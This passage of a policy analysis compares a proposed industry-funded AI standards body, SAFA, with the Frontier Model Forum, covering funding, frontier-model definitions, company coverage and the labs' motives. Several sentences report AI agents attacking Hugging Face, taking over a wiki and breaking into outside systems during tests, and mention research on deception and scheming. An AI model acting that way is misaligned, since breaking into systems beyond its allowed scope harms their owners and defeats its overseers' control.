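The proposal doesn't specify where the neutral money would come from. Read literally, its funding rule would exclude some of the most likely donors. Jaan Tallinn, who helped pay for the AI Safety Fund, was an early investor in both DeepMind and Anthropic. Schmidt Sciences, another of the fund's donors, gets its money from a former chief executive of Google. A workable rule would probably have to allow donors with old ties to AI companies, provided they had no say over the standards.

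### Whether only the labs can pay

The practical objection is that nobody else has enough money, computing power or skilled people. Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year. The Forum's 2024 revenue would have paid two such engineers for a year. At the same rate, a testing staff of 100 would cost $100 million a year, not including computers.

Thomas doubts that Congress would pay such salaries or provide steady funding. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* similarly argues for charging the member companies, whose payments could cover evaluators and testing equipment without depending on annual budgets. However, its author assumes that the government would keep the final say over which rules became binding, whereas SAFA would be funded by the industry without that check.

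Governments can also pay for this work. In 2023 the British government put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, which has hired researchers from leading labs and tests frontier models. American politicians could do the same, though they may well not do so soon. Public money also leaves the access problem unsolved, because the British institute still depends on the labs' cooperation.

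The labs have partly caused the shortage of talent. Nguyen complained that they hire the competent auditors and then ask why there are none elsewhere. Engineers on loan from the labs would help, and Thomas would use them on the committees that draft rules. But an engineer who expects to return to Anthropic in a year may hesitate to write a rule that delays Anthropic's next model. The Council on Foreign Relations paper favors building a separate profession instead, with scholarships, stable careers and rules on conflicts of interest, so that evaluators don't treat the job as a step towards working at a lab. That would take years, but SAFA hopes to open within months.

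Industry funding need not give any one lab control of a standards body. Thomas proposes a charge on companies that sell computing power, which they would pass on to all their customers. A law would set a minimum and a maximum, so that nobody could underfund the body. This would dilute the influence of a lab such as Anthropic. It would do less to limit the influence of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which sell much of the world's computing power and also develop frontier models. SAFA couldn't impose the charge itself, since only a government can tax companies that haven't agreed to pay.

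The same design includes a stronger board than FINRA's. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three, and each new governor would need majority support from both groups. This requirement should produce governors whom the labs respect, but it has a serious drawback: the industry governors could block anyone they considered too critical.

Thomas and the Council on Foreign Relations authors would both let industry pay for expensive testing equipment, but they disagree about who should write the rules. Thomas thinks insiders can do it faster and better than officials, while Duffy thinks AI companies should not define what counts as safe for their own products.

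Duffy has the better argument on the pass marks. Lab engineers can explain what a test misses without deciding how many failures are acceptable. Setting the pass marks would also be relatively cheap, because it requires perhaps a few dozen good people and far less computing power than running the tests. A foundation or a government could afford that even if the labs paid for everything else.

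## Which companies, models and risks each body covers

A pass mark affects only the models that must be tested, so choosing those models gives as much power to favour one company over another as setting the mark. According to 李, SAFA would write its own criteria and benchmarks for deciding which models need assessment, but no draft is public. It could choose from definitions already in use elsewhere.

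### Three ways to define a frontier model

The Frontier Model Forum counts a general-purpose model as a frontier model if it outperforms every other model that has been on wide release for at least 12 months, either on ordinary benchmarks or on tests of dangerous capabilities. The Forum uses this definition for membership, and deliberately made it broader than the current state of the art so that more companies could contribute. The founders' 2023 launch announcement used a narrower definition, which covered only models that exceeded the most advanced existing models and so excluded those that merely matched them.

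Hassabis would use scores instead, and count any model that reached the standards body's benchmark thresholds.

Legislators have mostly chosen to count the calculations a computer performs while a model learns. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, while California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶, according to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026). A common rule of thumb is six calculations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, had 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, which works out at roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations. That is nearly four times the EU threshold but well under half the threshold in California and New York.

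An invented example shows how far apart these tests can be. Three models take the same benchmark:

- Model A scores 60. It goes on wide release in January 2025, and no earlier model has done as well. Its training took 2 × 10²⁵ calculations.
- Model B scores 80. It comes out on 1 September 2025, after 2 × 10²⁶ calculations.
- Model C scores 70. It comes out in June 2026, after 5 × 10²⁵ calculations.

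On 1 July 2026, only A has been out for at least 12 months. C beats A, so it counts as a frontier model under the Forum's test, even though B is better than C. By 1 October, B has been out for 13 months, so C no longer counts. C would not have counted on either date under a fixed threshold of 75.

| Does it count as frontier? | A (60) | B (80) | C (70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Forum's test on 1 July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
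| The Forum's test on 1 October 2026 | No | Yes | No |
| Fixed threshold of 75 | No | Yes | No |
| EU line of 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| California and New York line of 10²⁶ | No | Yes | No |

A is still on the list in July, though it is 18 months old and has the lowest score. In effect, a model stays on the Forum's frontier until a better one has been on wide release for a year. A and C therefore leave the list on the same day, one year after B's wide release.

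### What each test rewards and misses

The Forum's test allows a company to be up to about a year behind the leaders. This suits a membership association, because a member doesn't lose its standing as soon as a rival releases a better model.

It would be a poor way to decide which models need safety testing. C is as useful to an attacker in October as it was in July. By October the attacker has had a year to use B, so C may add little danger, but only if it is guarded at least as well as B. If B refuses to help with a cyberattack, while C's developer has published its weights and anyone can train the refusals out, C may be more dangerous. Time is also counted only from wide release, so a very strong model that a lab keeps for its own staff never pushes an older one off the frontier.

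A fixed threshold treats models with the same score the same way, whatever the date. It rewards doing well on the chosen benchmarks, and Hassabis hoped the prestige of the title would make labs want to qualify. But a lab that wanted to avoid testing might stop at 74 or train its model to do badly on the benchmark. The threshold would also miss any danger that the benchmarks don't measure. Hassabis wanted the thresholds to keep pace with the technology, which brings back some of the problem with the Forum's test. If the body raised the threshold from 75 to 85, B would fall below it without having become any safer. His essay doesn't say whether B would keep its title.

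Computation is a practical measure because a lab knows how much it will use before training starts and can plan for any duties that follow. But it doesn't measure what the model can do. If the computation needed to reach a given ability halved every year, an ability that took 10²⁶ calculations in 2026 would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in 2029, far below California's threshold. Distilling a stronger model could bring the computation down that far sooner. A fixed threshold also covers a growing number of ordinary models as labs use more computation for training. Rijo cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of 33 publicly disclosed models, from 12 developers, at or above 10²⁵ calculations by June 2025.

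The EU deals with some of this by allowing exceptions. A developer can argue that its model doesn't have the most advanced capabilities despite crossing the threshold, and the European Commission can designate a model that falls below it. California and New York add a revenue test, so the heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. That spares most start-ups, but it would also spare a well-funded lab that trained an enormous model before selling anything.

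SAFA could combine these approaches. For example, every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power could take a short capability test, and only those that did well would get the full assessment. SAFA would also need a way to cover models trained with less computing power that turned out to be unexpectedly capable. No report says whether the working group has considered this.

### Who is in and who is out

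The companies line up differently for the Forum, SAFA and the White House accord of September 2026:

| Company | The Forum | SAFA | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Founders | Planners (reported) | Signed |
| Microsoft | Founder | Not among the reported planners | Did not sign |
| Amazon | Joined in 2024 | Not among the reported planners | Did not sign |
| Meta | Joined in 2024 | Outside the first round of assessments (reported) | Signed |
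| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Not a member | Role unknown | Signed |
| Nvidia | Not a member | Role unknown | Signed |
| Chinese developers | None | Role unknown | None |

A company could be involved in SAFA by writing its rules, joining as a member or having to submit models. 李 reports that Meta and many open-weight developers are not expected to be in the first round of assessments, but could come under SAFA's standards later if their models became capable enough. The working group had not settled who could join, so Meta could conceivably get a vote before SAFA tested any of its models. SAFA could also judge Meta's models against rules that Meta had no part in writing.

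Microsoft's absence is the most surprising, since it helped found the Forum. No report explains it, and the planners may just have started with a small group. Microsoft also did not sign the White House accord, although its chief executive attended the lunch where the other companies agreed to it, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign* (2026).

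The split between companies that sell closed models and companies that favour open ones is not clear enough to explain who is planning SAFA. In July 2026 Microsoft joined an Nvidia-led group that builds open tools for cyber defence (Sweezy, 2026, *NVIDIA Rallies Major Tech Giants For Open Secure AI Alliance*). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were missing from that group (Uko, 2026, *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance*) and from an open letter defending open-weight models (James, 2026, *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*), but OpenAI later signed the letter (TechRadar, *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*).

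The absence of Microsoft and Amazon matters in practice because both are large cloud providers, among the few companies that could make a SAFA standard hard to ignore. If they never join, SAFA will have to persuade them to support its standards as non-members.

### Meta's Muse as a test case

On 12 October 2026, 18 days after the SAFA plan leaked, Meta released Muse Wonder, a model that it said had reached the frontier. Its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, claimed that the model matched ChatGPT and Claude on coding and on financial and legal work. Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, points out that Meta published no benchmarks to support this and that it was the company's third such claim of the year. Meta did publish scores for the first Muse model, in April, and they put it fourth on one index, with 52 points against 57 for the leaders.

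Muse Wonder could meet the Forum's definition even if Meta's claim is false. It only has to beat the models that were widely released by 12 October 2025, which it could do while being months behind the current leaders. The April model probably qualified too, since few if any models from April 2025 are likely to have scored 52 on the same index.

If SAFA had set a fixed threshold on that index, a threshold of 50 would have covered the April model and one of 55 would have excluded it. Either number would be defensible, and three of Meta's direct competitors would be choosing between them.

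Muse Wonder almost certainly exceeds the European computation threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 exceeded it in 2024, and a model meant to match ChatGPT in late 2026 is very unlikely to have needed less computation. Muse Wonder may also exceed the American threshold, but this is less certain because Meta has not published how much computation the model took.

Leaving Meta out of the first round may have been fair given its models in September, but it would be much harder to defend at a launch in early 2027. If the founders accept Meta's claim that it has caught up, they should include Muse Wonder; otherwise, they should publish the score that keeps it out. They could get a score without Meta's permission, because developers can already pay to use the model. Meta would also be in a weak position to object to testing after making that claim to customers and investors. Its shares rose by as much as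 4.7% on the news. Companies have good reasons to say they are at the frontier when selling a model and to deny it when facing an assessment, so SAFA shouldn't let developers classify themselves.

Meta has not said whether it will publish Muse Wonder's weights, according to Constantin. If it does, any useful assessment would have to happen before release, because Meta could not fix copies that people had already downloaded.

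### xAI and the Chinese developers

xAI is not a member of the Forum, though its models are probably capable enough to qualify, since the US government already tests them as frontier systems. The Forum also requires a record of safety work and a willingness to contribute. Nobody has reported whether xAI ever applied.

Under the White House accord, xAI's parent SpaceX has promised to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, as have Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The Next Web's *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (2026) reports that the promise is voluntary and sets no deadline for finishing the audits. SAFA hopes to certify auditors, but it will probably not exist in time to approve these. Three signatories with no reported role in planning SAFA will therefore have chosen their own auditors, and may see little reason to change them later.

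All six Forum members are American. The published membership conditions don't exclude Chinese companies, but one would fit awkwardly, because the Forum helps members stop rivals, including Chinese ones, from copying their models. Hassabis's design would cover Chinese models by controlling access to the US market. SAFA, with no government behind it, could only invite Chinese developers to take part. Some might accept, since the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024.

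SAFA could also test many Chinese models even if their developers refused access, because anyone can download an open-weight model. CAISI published an evaluation of several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025. SAFA could only test these models after release, which is too late to prevent the first misuse, but customers could still see how they compared with the models of SAFA's founders.

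### Which risks each body covers

The Forum concentrates on serious harm from people misusing AI, mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and advanced cyberattacks. It also does some work on harm from models doing things that nobody wanted. Members can share information about AI that acts without human control, and the AI Safety Fund has paid for research on scheming, but none of the Forum's five technical reports is mainly about loss of control.

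Hassabis wanted a standards body to cover both, including deception by AI agents. In his essay, he also called for models to produce reasoning that people can read, which would help testers spot deception. If only a machine can follow the reasoning, testers have to guess how the model reached its answer. He also warned about systems that improve themselves, but the essay proposes no specific test for them.

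No report lists the risks that SAFA would test for, but they would almost certainly include cyberattacks and biological weapons, because its founders already test for both. SAFA may also test for deception and loss of control, though this is less certain. The best evidence is the reported plan for rules on safety and security incidents, which came soon after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and took over the German wiki. Since OpenAI would help write the rules, they would probably cover incidents like these.

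If SAFA does cover misbehaviour, a test based on benchmark scores will miss some of the models it should cover. The harm a misbehaving model can do depends on what it has access to as well as how capable it is. Model C, running unattended on a hospital's servers, could do more damage by accident than Model B in a chat window. A model can also misbehave inside the lab before any customer has seen it.

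Congress is considering wider coverage than either body is known to plan. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a draft bill called the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external use, and would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. Neither the Forum's mandates nor SAFA's reported tasks cover the pace of development, though Hassabis's design included a brief provision for a coordinated slowdown.

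### Whether standards would keep smaller companies out

李 reports that some people in the industry fear SAFA would become a barrier to entry, particularly for open-weight developers. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Complying with a standard has fixed costs. A developer has to hire an auditor, set up secure access and keep records, whether it has 50 customers or 50 million.
2. Large labs can spread these costs over far more revenue. A bill of $5 million a year is 0.01% of revenue for a lab that takes in $50 billion, and 25% for a start-up that takes in $20 million.
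3. Ignoring the standard becomes costly too, once government buyers, cloud providers or insurers start to ask for it.
4. The large labs write the standard, so it fits what they already do and they learn its contents first.
5. Some smaller developers therefore give up or never start, and the large labs face less competition.

There is decent evidence that fixed compliance costs can have this effect. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites used about 15% fewer suppliers of advertising and visitor-tracking tools in the week after Europe's data protection law took effect in 2018. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, which left the market for these tools about 17% more concentrated. The brokerage industry, which FINRA oversees, has shrunk from about 5,000 firms in 2007 to about 3,300 in 2023, though the financial crisis and ordinary mergers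 explain at least some of that.

Whether customers will demand SAFA's standards is much less certain. A voluntary standard places no burden on a start-up if no important buyer asks for it.

The critics have a stronger case about who writes the rules. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who lead the three labs now planning SAFA, of trying to capture AI regulation for their own companies. LeCun was not neutral, since Meta competed with all three labs, but a private body in which they write the standards is fairly close to what he warned about.

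Companies consulted early about how models will be reviewed can gain an advantage over others. The White House finished a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models on 1 August 2026 and showed it only to selected companies, generally leaving out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked for it to be published, arguing that secrecy entrenches the biggest labs, according to The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (2026). SAFA would have the same problem if its founders knew the tests months before anyone else.

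The main reply is that smaller companies could be exempt. Hassabis's design leaves out every model below the frontier, and specifically mentions start-ups and universities. A company that builds a legal assistant on top of someone else's model would pay nothing. A company that can spend $500 million training a frontier model can presumably also afford a $5 million audit.

This answer works well for most small companies, but less well for the few that might catch up with the founders. They would have to pay the full cost as soon as they became serious competitors. Some of them also train models far more cheaply than the large labs do. DeepSeek put the final training run of its V3 model, released in 2024, at about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research. A $5 million compliance bill would nearly have doubled that. An exemption based on scores would also cover a low-scoring model with dangerous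 access, like the one on the hospital's servers.

SAFA could charge developers in proportion to their revenue, which would lower fees for smaller developers but not their internal costs. Publishing draft standards to everyone on the same day would remove the founders' head start. Open-source representatives on the board could address the remaining complaint, about votes. Hassabis wanted them on the board of his standards body, but no report mentions any for SAFA.

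## Why the labs proposed a new body

According to the September reports, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted a standards body under federal oversight, and turned to a private one after the White House plan stalled. This explains why SAFA has no government role, but not why the companies planned a new organisation when they already had the Forum.

### How the White House plan failed

Before Hassabis published his design, the White House had already backed away from an executive order on voluntary government testing of new AI models. President Trump had been about to sign it in May 2026. Under the order, companies might have shared a model with the government up to 90 days before release, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Semafor reported that the White House put the order on hold after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the venture capitalist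 David Sacks argued against it, and that OpenAI had supported it. Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, worried that the voluntary review could become mandatory, according to The Standard. Musk denied any part in the decision.

In early June Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity. It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' cyberattack abilities and to decide when a model counts as a "covered frontier model" (Axios, *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026).

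The same month, an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, with no established procedure to follow, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. Hoping to avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to government-vetted partners.

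Hassabis had spent months promoting a standards body to the Trump administration, other lab leaders and European officials. When he went public on 14 July, he told Axios that he hoped it would be operating before the end of the year, which is also the earliest launch date reported for SAFA. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan based on FINRA. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop the plan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article.

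李 of Cailian Press reports that representatives of the three labs began meeting regularly in July. At first they wanted a public-private partnership under federal supervision. The White House had drafted an executive order to create such a body but had in effect shelved it by the end of the summer.

The reports give different reasons why the plan stalled. Stan writes that the draft didn't win enough support inside the administration. 李 of Cailian Press also mentions a lack of agreement within the AI industry and a shift in the government's priorities. 李 of Wallstreetcn attributes the stall to public opposition from Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia.

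These accounts are compatible if the two executives' objections swayed officials, but that is an inference. Zuckerberg also appears in the story of the May order, so somebody may have confused the two episodes. The Straits Times reported that Huang called predictions of AI disaster "irresponsible" on 14 September, but the draft had already been dropped by then.

The White House then asked the three labs to first agree on standards among themselves, according to 李 of Wallstreetcn. The working group had been meeting since July, so this request probably didn't start it, but it may be why the group continued without the government. The request, as reported, didn't call for a new organisation, so the companies could have held the same talks at the Forum.

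Meanwhile, a series of incidents made the subject more urgent:

- In July, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test.
- Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, as it recounts in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).
- In September, Google's Gemini joined the list, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).
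- On 4 September, researchers published their evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over the German wiki.

Each of the three companies planning SAFA therefore had an embarrassing incident to explain. But Hassabis had been promoting the idea for months before July, so it can't have come from the incidents.

### What the labs have said

Hassabis mainly argued that competition was pushing AI forward faster than anyone could understand it. In the Axios interview, he also called for a more "systematic" approach to regulation and said the crackdown on Anthropic had shown the need for one.

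SAFA could help with the first problem but not much with the second. Without an agreement with the government, a lab could pass every SAFA test and still have its model frozen overnight.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the company's reasons in September, when he wrote that two things had convinced him the industry must slow down. AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and a swarm of agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He argued that coordination would give the labs time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage.

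Rival labs have a good reason to act together on safety. If one lab delays a launch by two months to fix a safety problem, its customers may leave for a competitor that didn't take the time. International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast Discussed Creating a New* (2026) suggested that a joint body could let competitors coordinate on safety without any of them slowing down alone.

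OpenAI has said the least about the design. It traced the idea to Hassabis in its September statement, and after the wiki incident it asked for an industry standard on disclosing such events. On 23 September, Altman asked the UN Security Council for national and international frontier AI standards and promised that OpenAI would slow down, according to Stan.

These are all reasons for having common standards. None of the three companies has publicly explained why the Forum could not write them, so every explanation is an inference. Of the five worth testing, the two that fit best, which could both be true, are that the Forum's other members would have made it hard to agree on binding rules, and that the labs wanted a structure a government could adopt later.

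### The Forum lacks the mandate

If this were the reason, SAFA's tasks should fall outside the Forum's purposes, and those purposes should be hard to change.

Some of the new body's planned tasks fall outside the Forum's remit. The Forum's guidance on outside assessors leaves out auditing and compliance, and it has no published power to inspect a member. But its founders had standards in mind from the start. On 21 July 2023, they and three other companies promised the White House that they would set up or join a forum to develop and adopt shared safety standards. They announced the Forum five days later. Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023) listed standards and independent evaluations among the Forum's goals. In *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Anthropic Form AI Industry Group*, Futurum Group also expected it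 to work on standards for frontier models.

The Frontier Model Forum's mandate doesn't look hard to change. Member companies control its board, and they have already let the Forum take over the AI Safety Fund, which another organisation used to run. Its tax status wouldn't prevent a change, since FINRA has the same status. The limits of the current mandate therefore only partly explain why the labs proposed a new body, since they don't explain why the members didn't expand that mandate instead.

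A better version of this argument is that the two jobs would interfere with each other. The Forum depends on rivals telling each other about flaws in their models. A lab might be less frank with an organisation that could use the information to fail its next model. American aviation has dealt with a similar problem by separating the jobs. Pilots can report their mistakes in confidence to NASA because they would be more guarded with the Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend their licences. Likewise, US brokerage firms have a trade association to speak for them and FINRA to police them. There is no sign that the labs thought of it this way, but it would be a respectable reason for keeping the Forum as it is.

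### The Forum's other members would block binding rules

If this explanation is right, we would expect SAFA's planners to be a small group of Forum members, and at least one of the members they left out to dislike binding rules.

Both predictions hold. Meta joined the Forum in 2024, and its chief executive reportedly helped stall the federal plan. The Forum also took about a year to produce an agreement on sharing information voluntarily. Its members would presumably have taken longer to agree on rules that could delay a product launch.

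The Forum's voting rules aren't public. If each of its six members has one vote, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have half the votes and would need one more company for a majority. Microsoft might have voted with them, since its chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised Hassabis's proposal in July, according to Peers in *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. But outvoting Meta would have achieved little, because Meta could have left the Forum.

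Microsoft is also the biggest problem for this explanation. If the planners wanted to leave out only the companies that objected, they had no obvious reason to leave out Microsoft, whose chief executive had just endorsed the idea. Amazon's position is unknown.

SAFA's standards would also be voluntary, as far as anyone has reported, which gives Meta less to object to. Zuckerberg may dislike government control more than self-policing. The Next Web reported that he drafted the White House accord, which promises outside audits. Opinions within Meta also vary. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, was among more than 1,200 lab employees who signed a July statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if necessary.

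However, the working group formed in July, when the plan still included federal supervision, and the accord came at the end of September. Meta would have been an awkward partner in July, and three companies can agree on a draft faster than six. The Forum's membership is therefore a good explanation of how SAFA began, but a weaker one of why Microsoft was still missing in September.

### A new name and outside leaders would be more credible

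Labs that wanted credibility would look for well-known outsiders to lead the body. If they were serious about it, they would also give those outsiders real control.

The working group discussed people who had served under three presidents. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted a board with an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. The Frontier Model Forum, by contrast, describes itself as industry-supported and apparently never formed the advisory board it promised.

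There is much less evidence of real control. No report says that SAFA's board would have an independent majority. The Forum could also have hired a famous chair and added outside directors without a new organisation.

A new name would do little to satisfy critics who object to the companies behind the body. On 13 September Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He wrote that everyone agreed AI needed guardrails, and that the dispute was over who would write them and whose interests they would protect. Cohere competes with these labs, so Gomez has a stake in the dispute.

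In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asked whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down and was preparing to sell its shares to the public. Both critics wrote before the name SAFA leaked, but their objections did not depend on what the body was called.

Foreign governments may be just as hard to convince. According to a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo are likely to be reluctant to let an American body with industry funding judge international standards. That reluctance would apply to SAFA as much as to the Forum.

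李 of Wallstreetcn reported that an unnamed person who had worked with the Forum doubted that creating such organisations would really solve the problems of governing AI. The person said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern about risk by setting up a new body.

The dates partly support this doubt. The Forum appeared five days after the companies made their promises to the White House in 2023, and the SAFA plan leaked at the end of a summer of incidents. But Hassabis was promoting a standards body well before those incidents, so SAFA is not just a reaction to bad publicity. The Forum also later produced the information-sharing agreement, which shows that a body set up under public pressure can still do useful work. The doubt is a reason to judge SAFA by what it makes labs do, but it is weak evidence about what the founders intended.

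### The labs want to shape or forestall law

Companies that want to prevent legislation would argue that self-regulation makes it unnecessary, or would fight bills that go further. Those that want to shape legislation would support it while pushing to base it on their own standards. The evidence for these two motives is very different.

#### The case against forestalling

The heads of all three labs have asked for outside authority over their companies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared their plans in July:

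- Amodei wanted a federal agency like the FAA, with the power to block a model's release from its first day.
- Hassabis wanted his FINRA-like body, which could start with voluntary reviews and later make them mandatory.
- Altman wanted an international forum led by the United States, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would certify countries and companies, and use access to frontier models and markets to get them to comply.

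OpenAI also supported the May order, and the three labs reportedly sought federal oversight before they turned to SAFA. Both suggest that the labs were not trying to keep the government out.

Amodei has gone furthest, outlining in November a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the labs, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. The government could block risky training. A lab might also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

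The details fit badly with an attempt to avoid regulation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that federal law should mainly be a minimum, which states could exceed in most areas, and that complying with it would not protect an AI company from being sued for harm it caused through carelessness. A company trying to avoid regulation would normally want a single federal law that overrides state laws and shields anyone who follows it. Mowshowitz, who considers Anthropic's safety efforts badly inadequate, strongly agrees with both of Amodei's positions.

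Anthropic also delayed training its next model. Amodei disclosed the delay in his essay, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

This evidence is inconclusive. A company risks little by calling for a law that Congress seems unlikely to pass, and 李 of Wallstreetcn reports that Congress was moving slowly before the November midterm elections. The November outline also comes from one company, so it is poor evidence of what Google and OpenAI want. A lab could sincerely support some law and still point to SAFA when legislators propose a stricter one.

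Someone can also want a law but think it will arrive too late. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. Someone who thinks political institutions are that slow might well set up a private body in the meantime.

#### Sacks's objection and the case for shaping

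Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry has gained control of the rules meant to restrain it.

Sacks's objection doesn't support the idea that Anthropic wants to forestall law, since he complains that Anthropic wants regulation and would profit from it. The large labs could profit, because compliance costs weigh more heavily on small competitors. Axios noted in July that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have lawyers and security teams. But Amodei's outline would also slow Anthropic's own research and leave it open to lawsuits and stricter state laws, so Anthropic would give up a lot to capture a regulator this way. Sacks is not neutral either, having reportedly opposed even the voluntary reviews in the May order.

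The charge is stronger when Gomez makes it against SAFA, by asking who writes the rules, than when Sacks makes it against Amodei's outline. Congress would debate the outline in public and could rewrite it, whereas three companies would write SAFA's standards themselves.

SAFA would give the labs a chance to shape the law, because Congress is working on the same subjects. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act. According to Obernolte's office, it would require independent audits and incident reports, and would replace differing state rules with a single national standard. Officials deciding what an audit should include would probably start with existing standards. If SAFA had written the only detailed ones, its founders would have a large say in the law without having to lobby.

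This motive is a plausible reason to write standards and is common in any industry, but it doesn't explain why the labs would bypass the Forum. Futurum Group observed in 2023 that the Forum's founders hoped to inform regulators and influence regulation through its work, and the labs could have kept using the Forum for that purpose.

### A government could adopt the structure later

If the labs were building SAFA for a government to take over, we would expect it to resemble the body the White House was considering. We would also expect its leaders to be acceptable to both parties and its founders to welcome any offer of federal supervision.

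SAFA closely follows the FINRA template but leaves out the government's role, which a later law could restore. The possible leaders include former officials from both Republican and Democratic administrations. The White House's reported request suggests that it might get involved once the labs had agreed. Hassabis's two-stage design also suggests that the government could become involved later.

FINRA's history shows that this can work. In the early 1930s, American investment bankers wrote a code of fair practice under a New Deal law. The Supreme Court struck down the law in 1935, but the bankers kept a voluntary organisation going. In 1938 Congress allowed such bodies to register with the SEC, and the next year the bankers' organisation became the National Association of Securities Dealers, which later became FINRA. The parallel with SAFA is close, because in both cases a federal plan collapsed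 and the industry carried on by itself. But in FINRA's case Congress acted within three years, and the government was already regulating Wall Street much more heavily.

If this explanation is right, the labs also have a reason to avoid the Forum. A government would have trouble handing regulatory powers to a trade association whose board consists entirely of its members' representatives. The companies would have to rebuild the Forum's board and separate its confidential exchanges from its enforcement work, and starting again might be easier. This is also an inference. A new body would have the same defect if its founders kept all the board seats.

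The government's role is the weakest part of this explanation. Trump has dismissed warnings about AI risk as "hoaxes", and the White House had already abandoned two plans for overseeing frontier models in about four months. Its reported request to the labs did not commit it to anything. No founder has publicly promised to place SAFA under federal supervision, and unnamed people told The Information only that SAFA would start without it.

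A future government might also prefer to license verifiers itself. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, explains that under the FRONTIER Act the government would license independent verification organisations to judge whether each very large developer has an adequate plan for reducing catastrophic risk. SAFA could apply to become one of these organisations or write the standards they use, but a certificate from SAFA itself might matter little under this arrangement.
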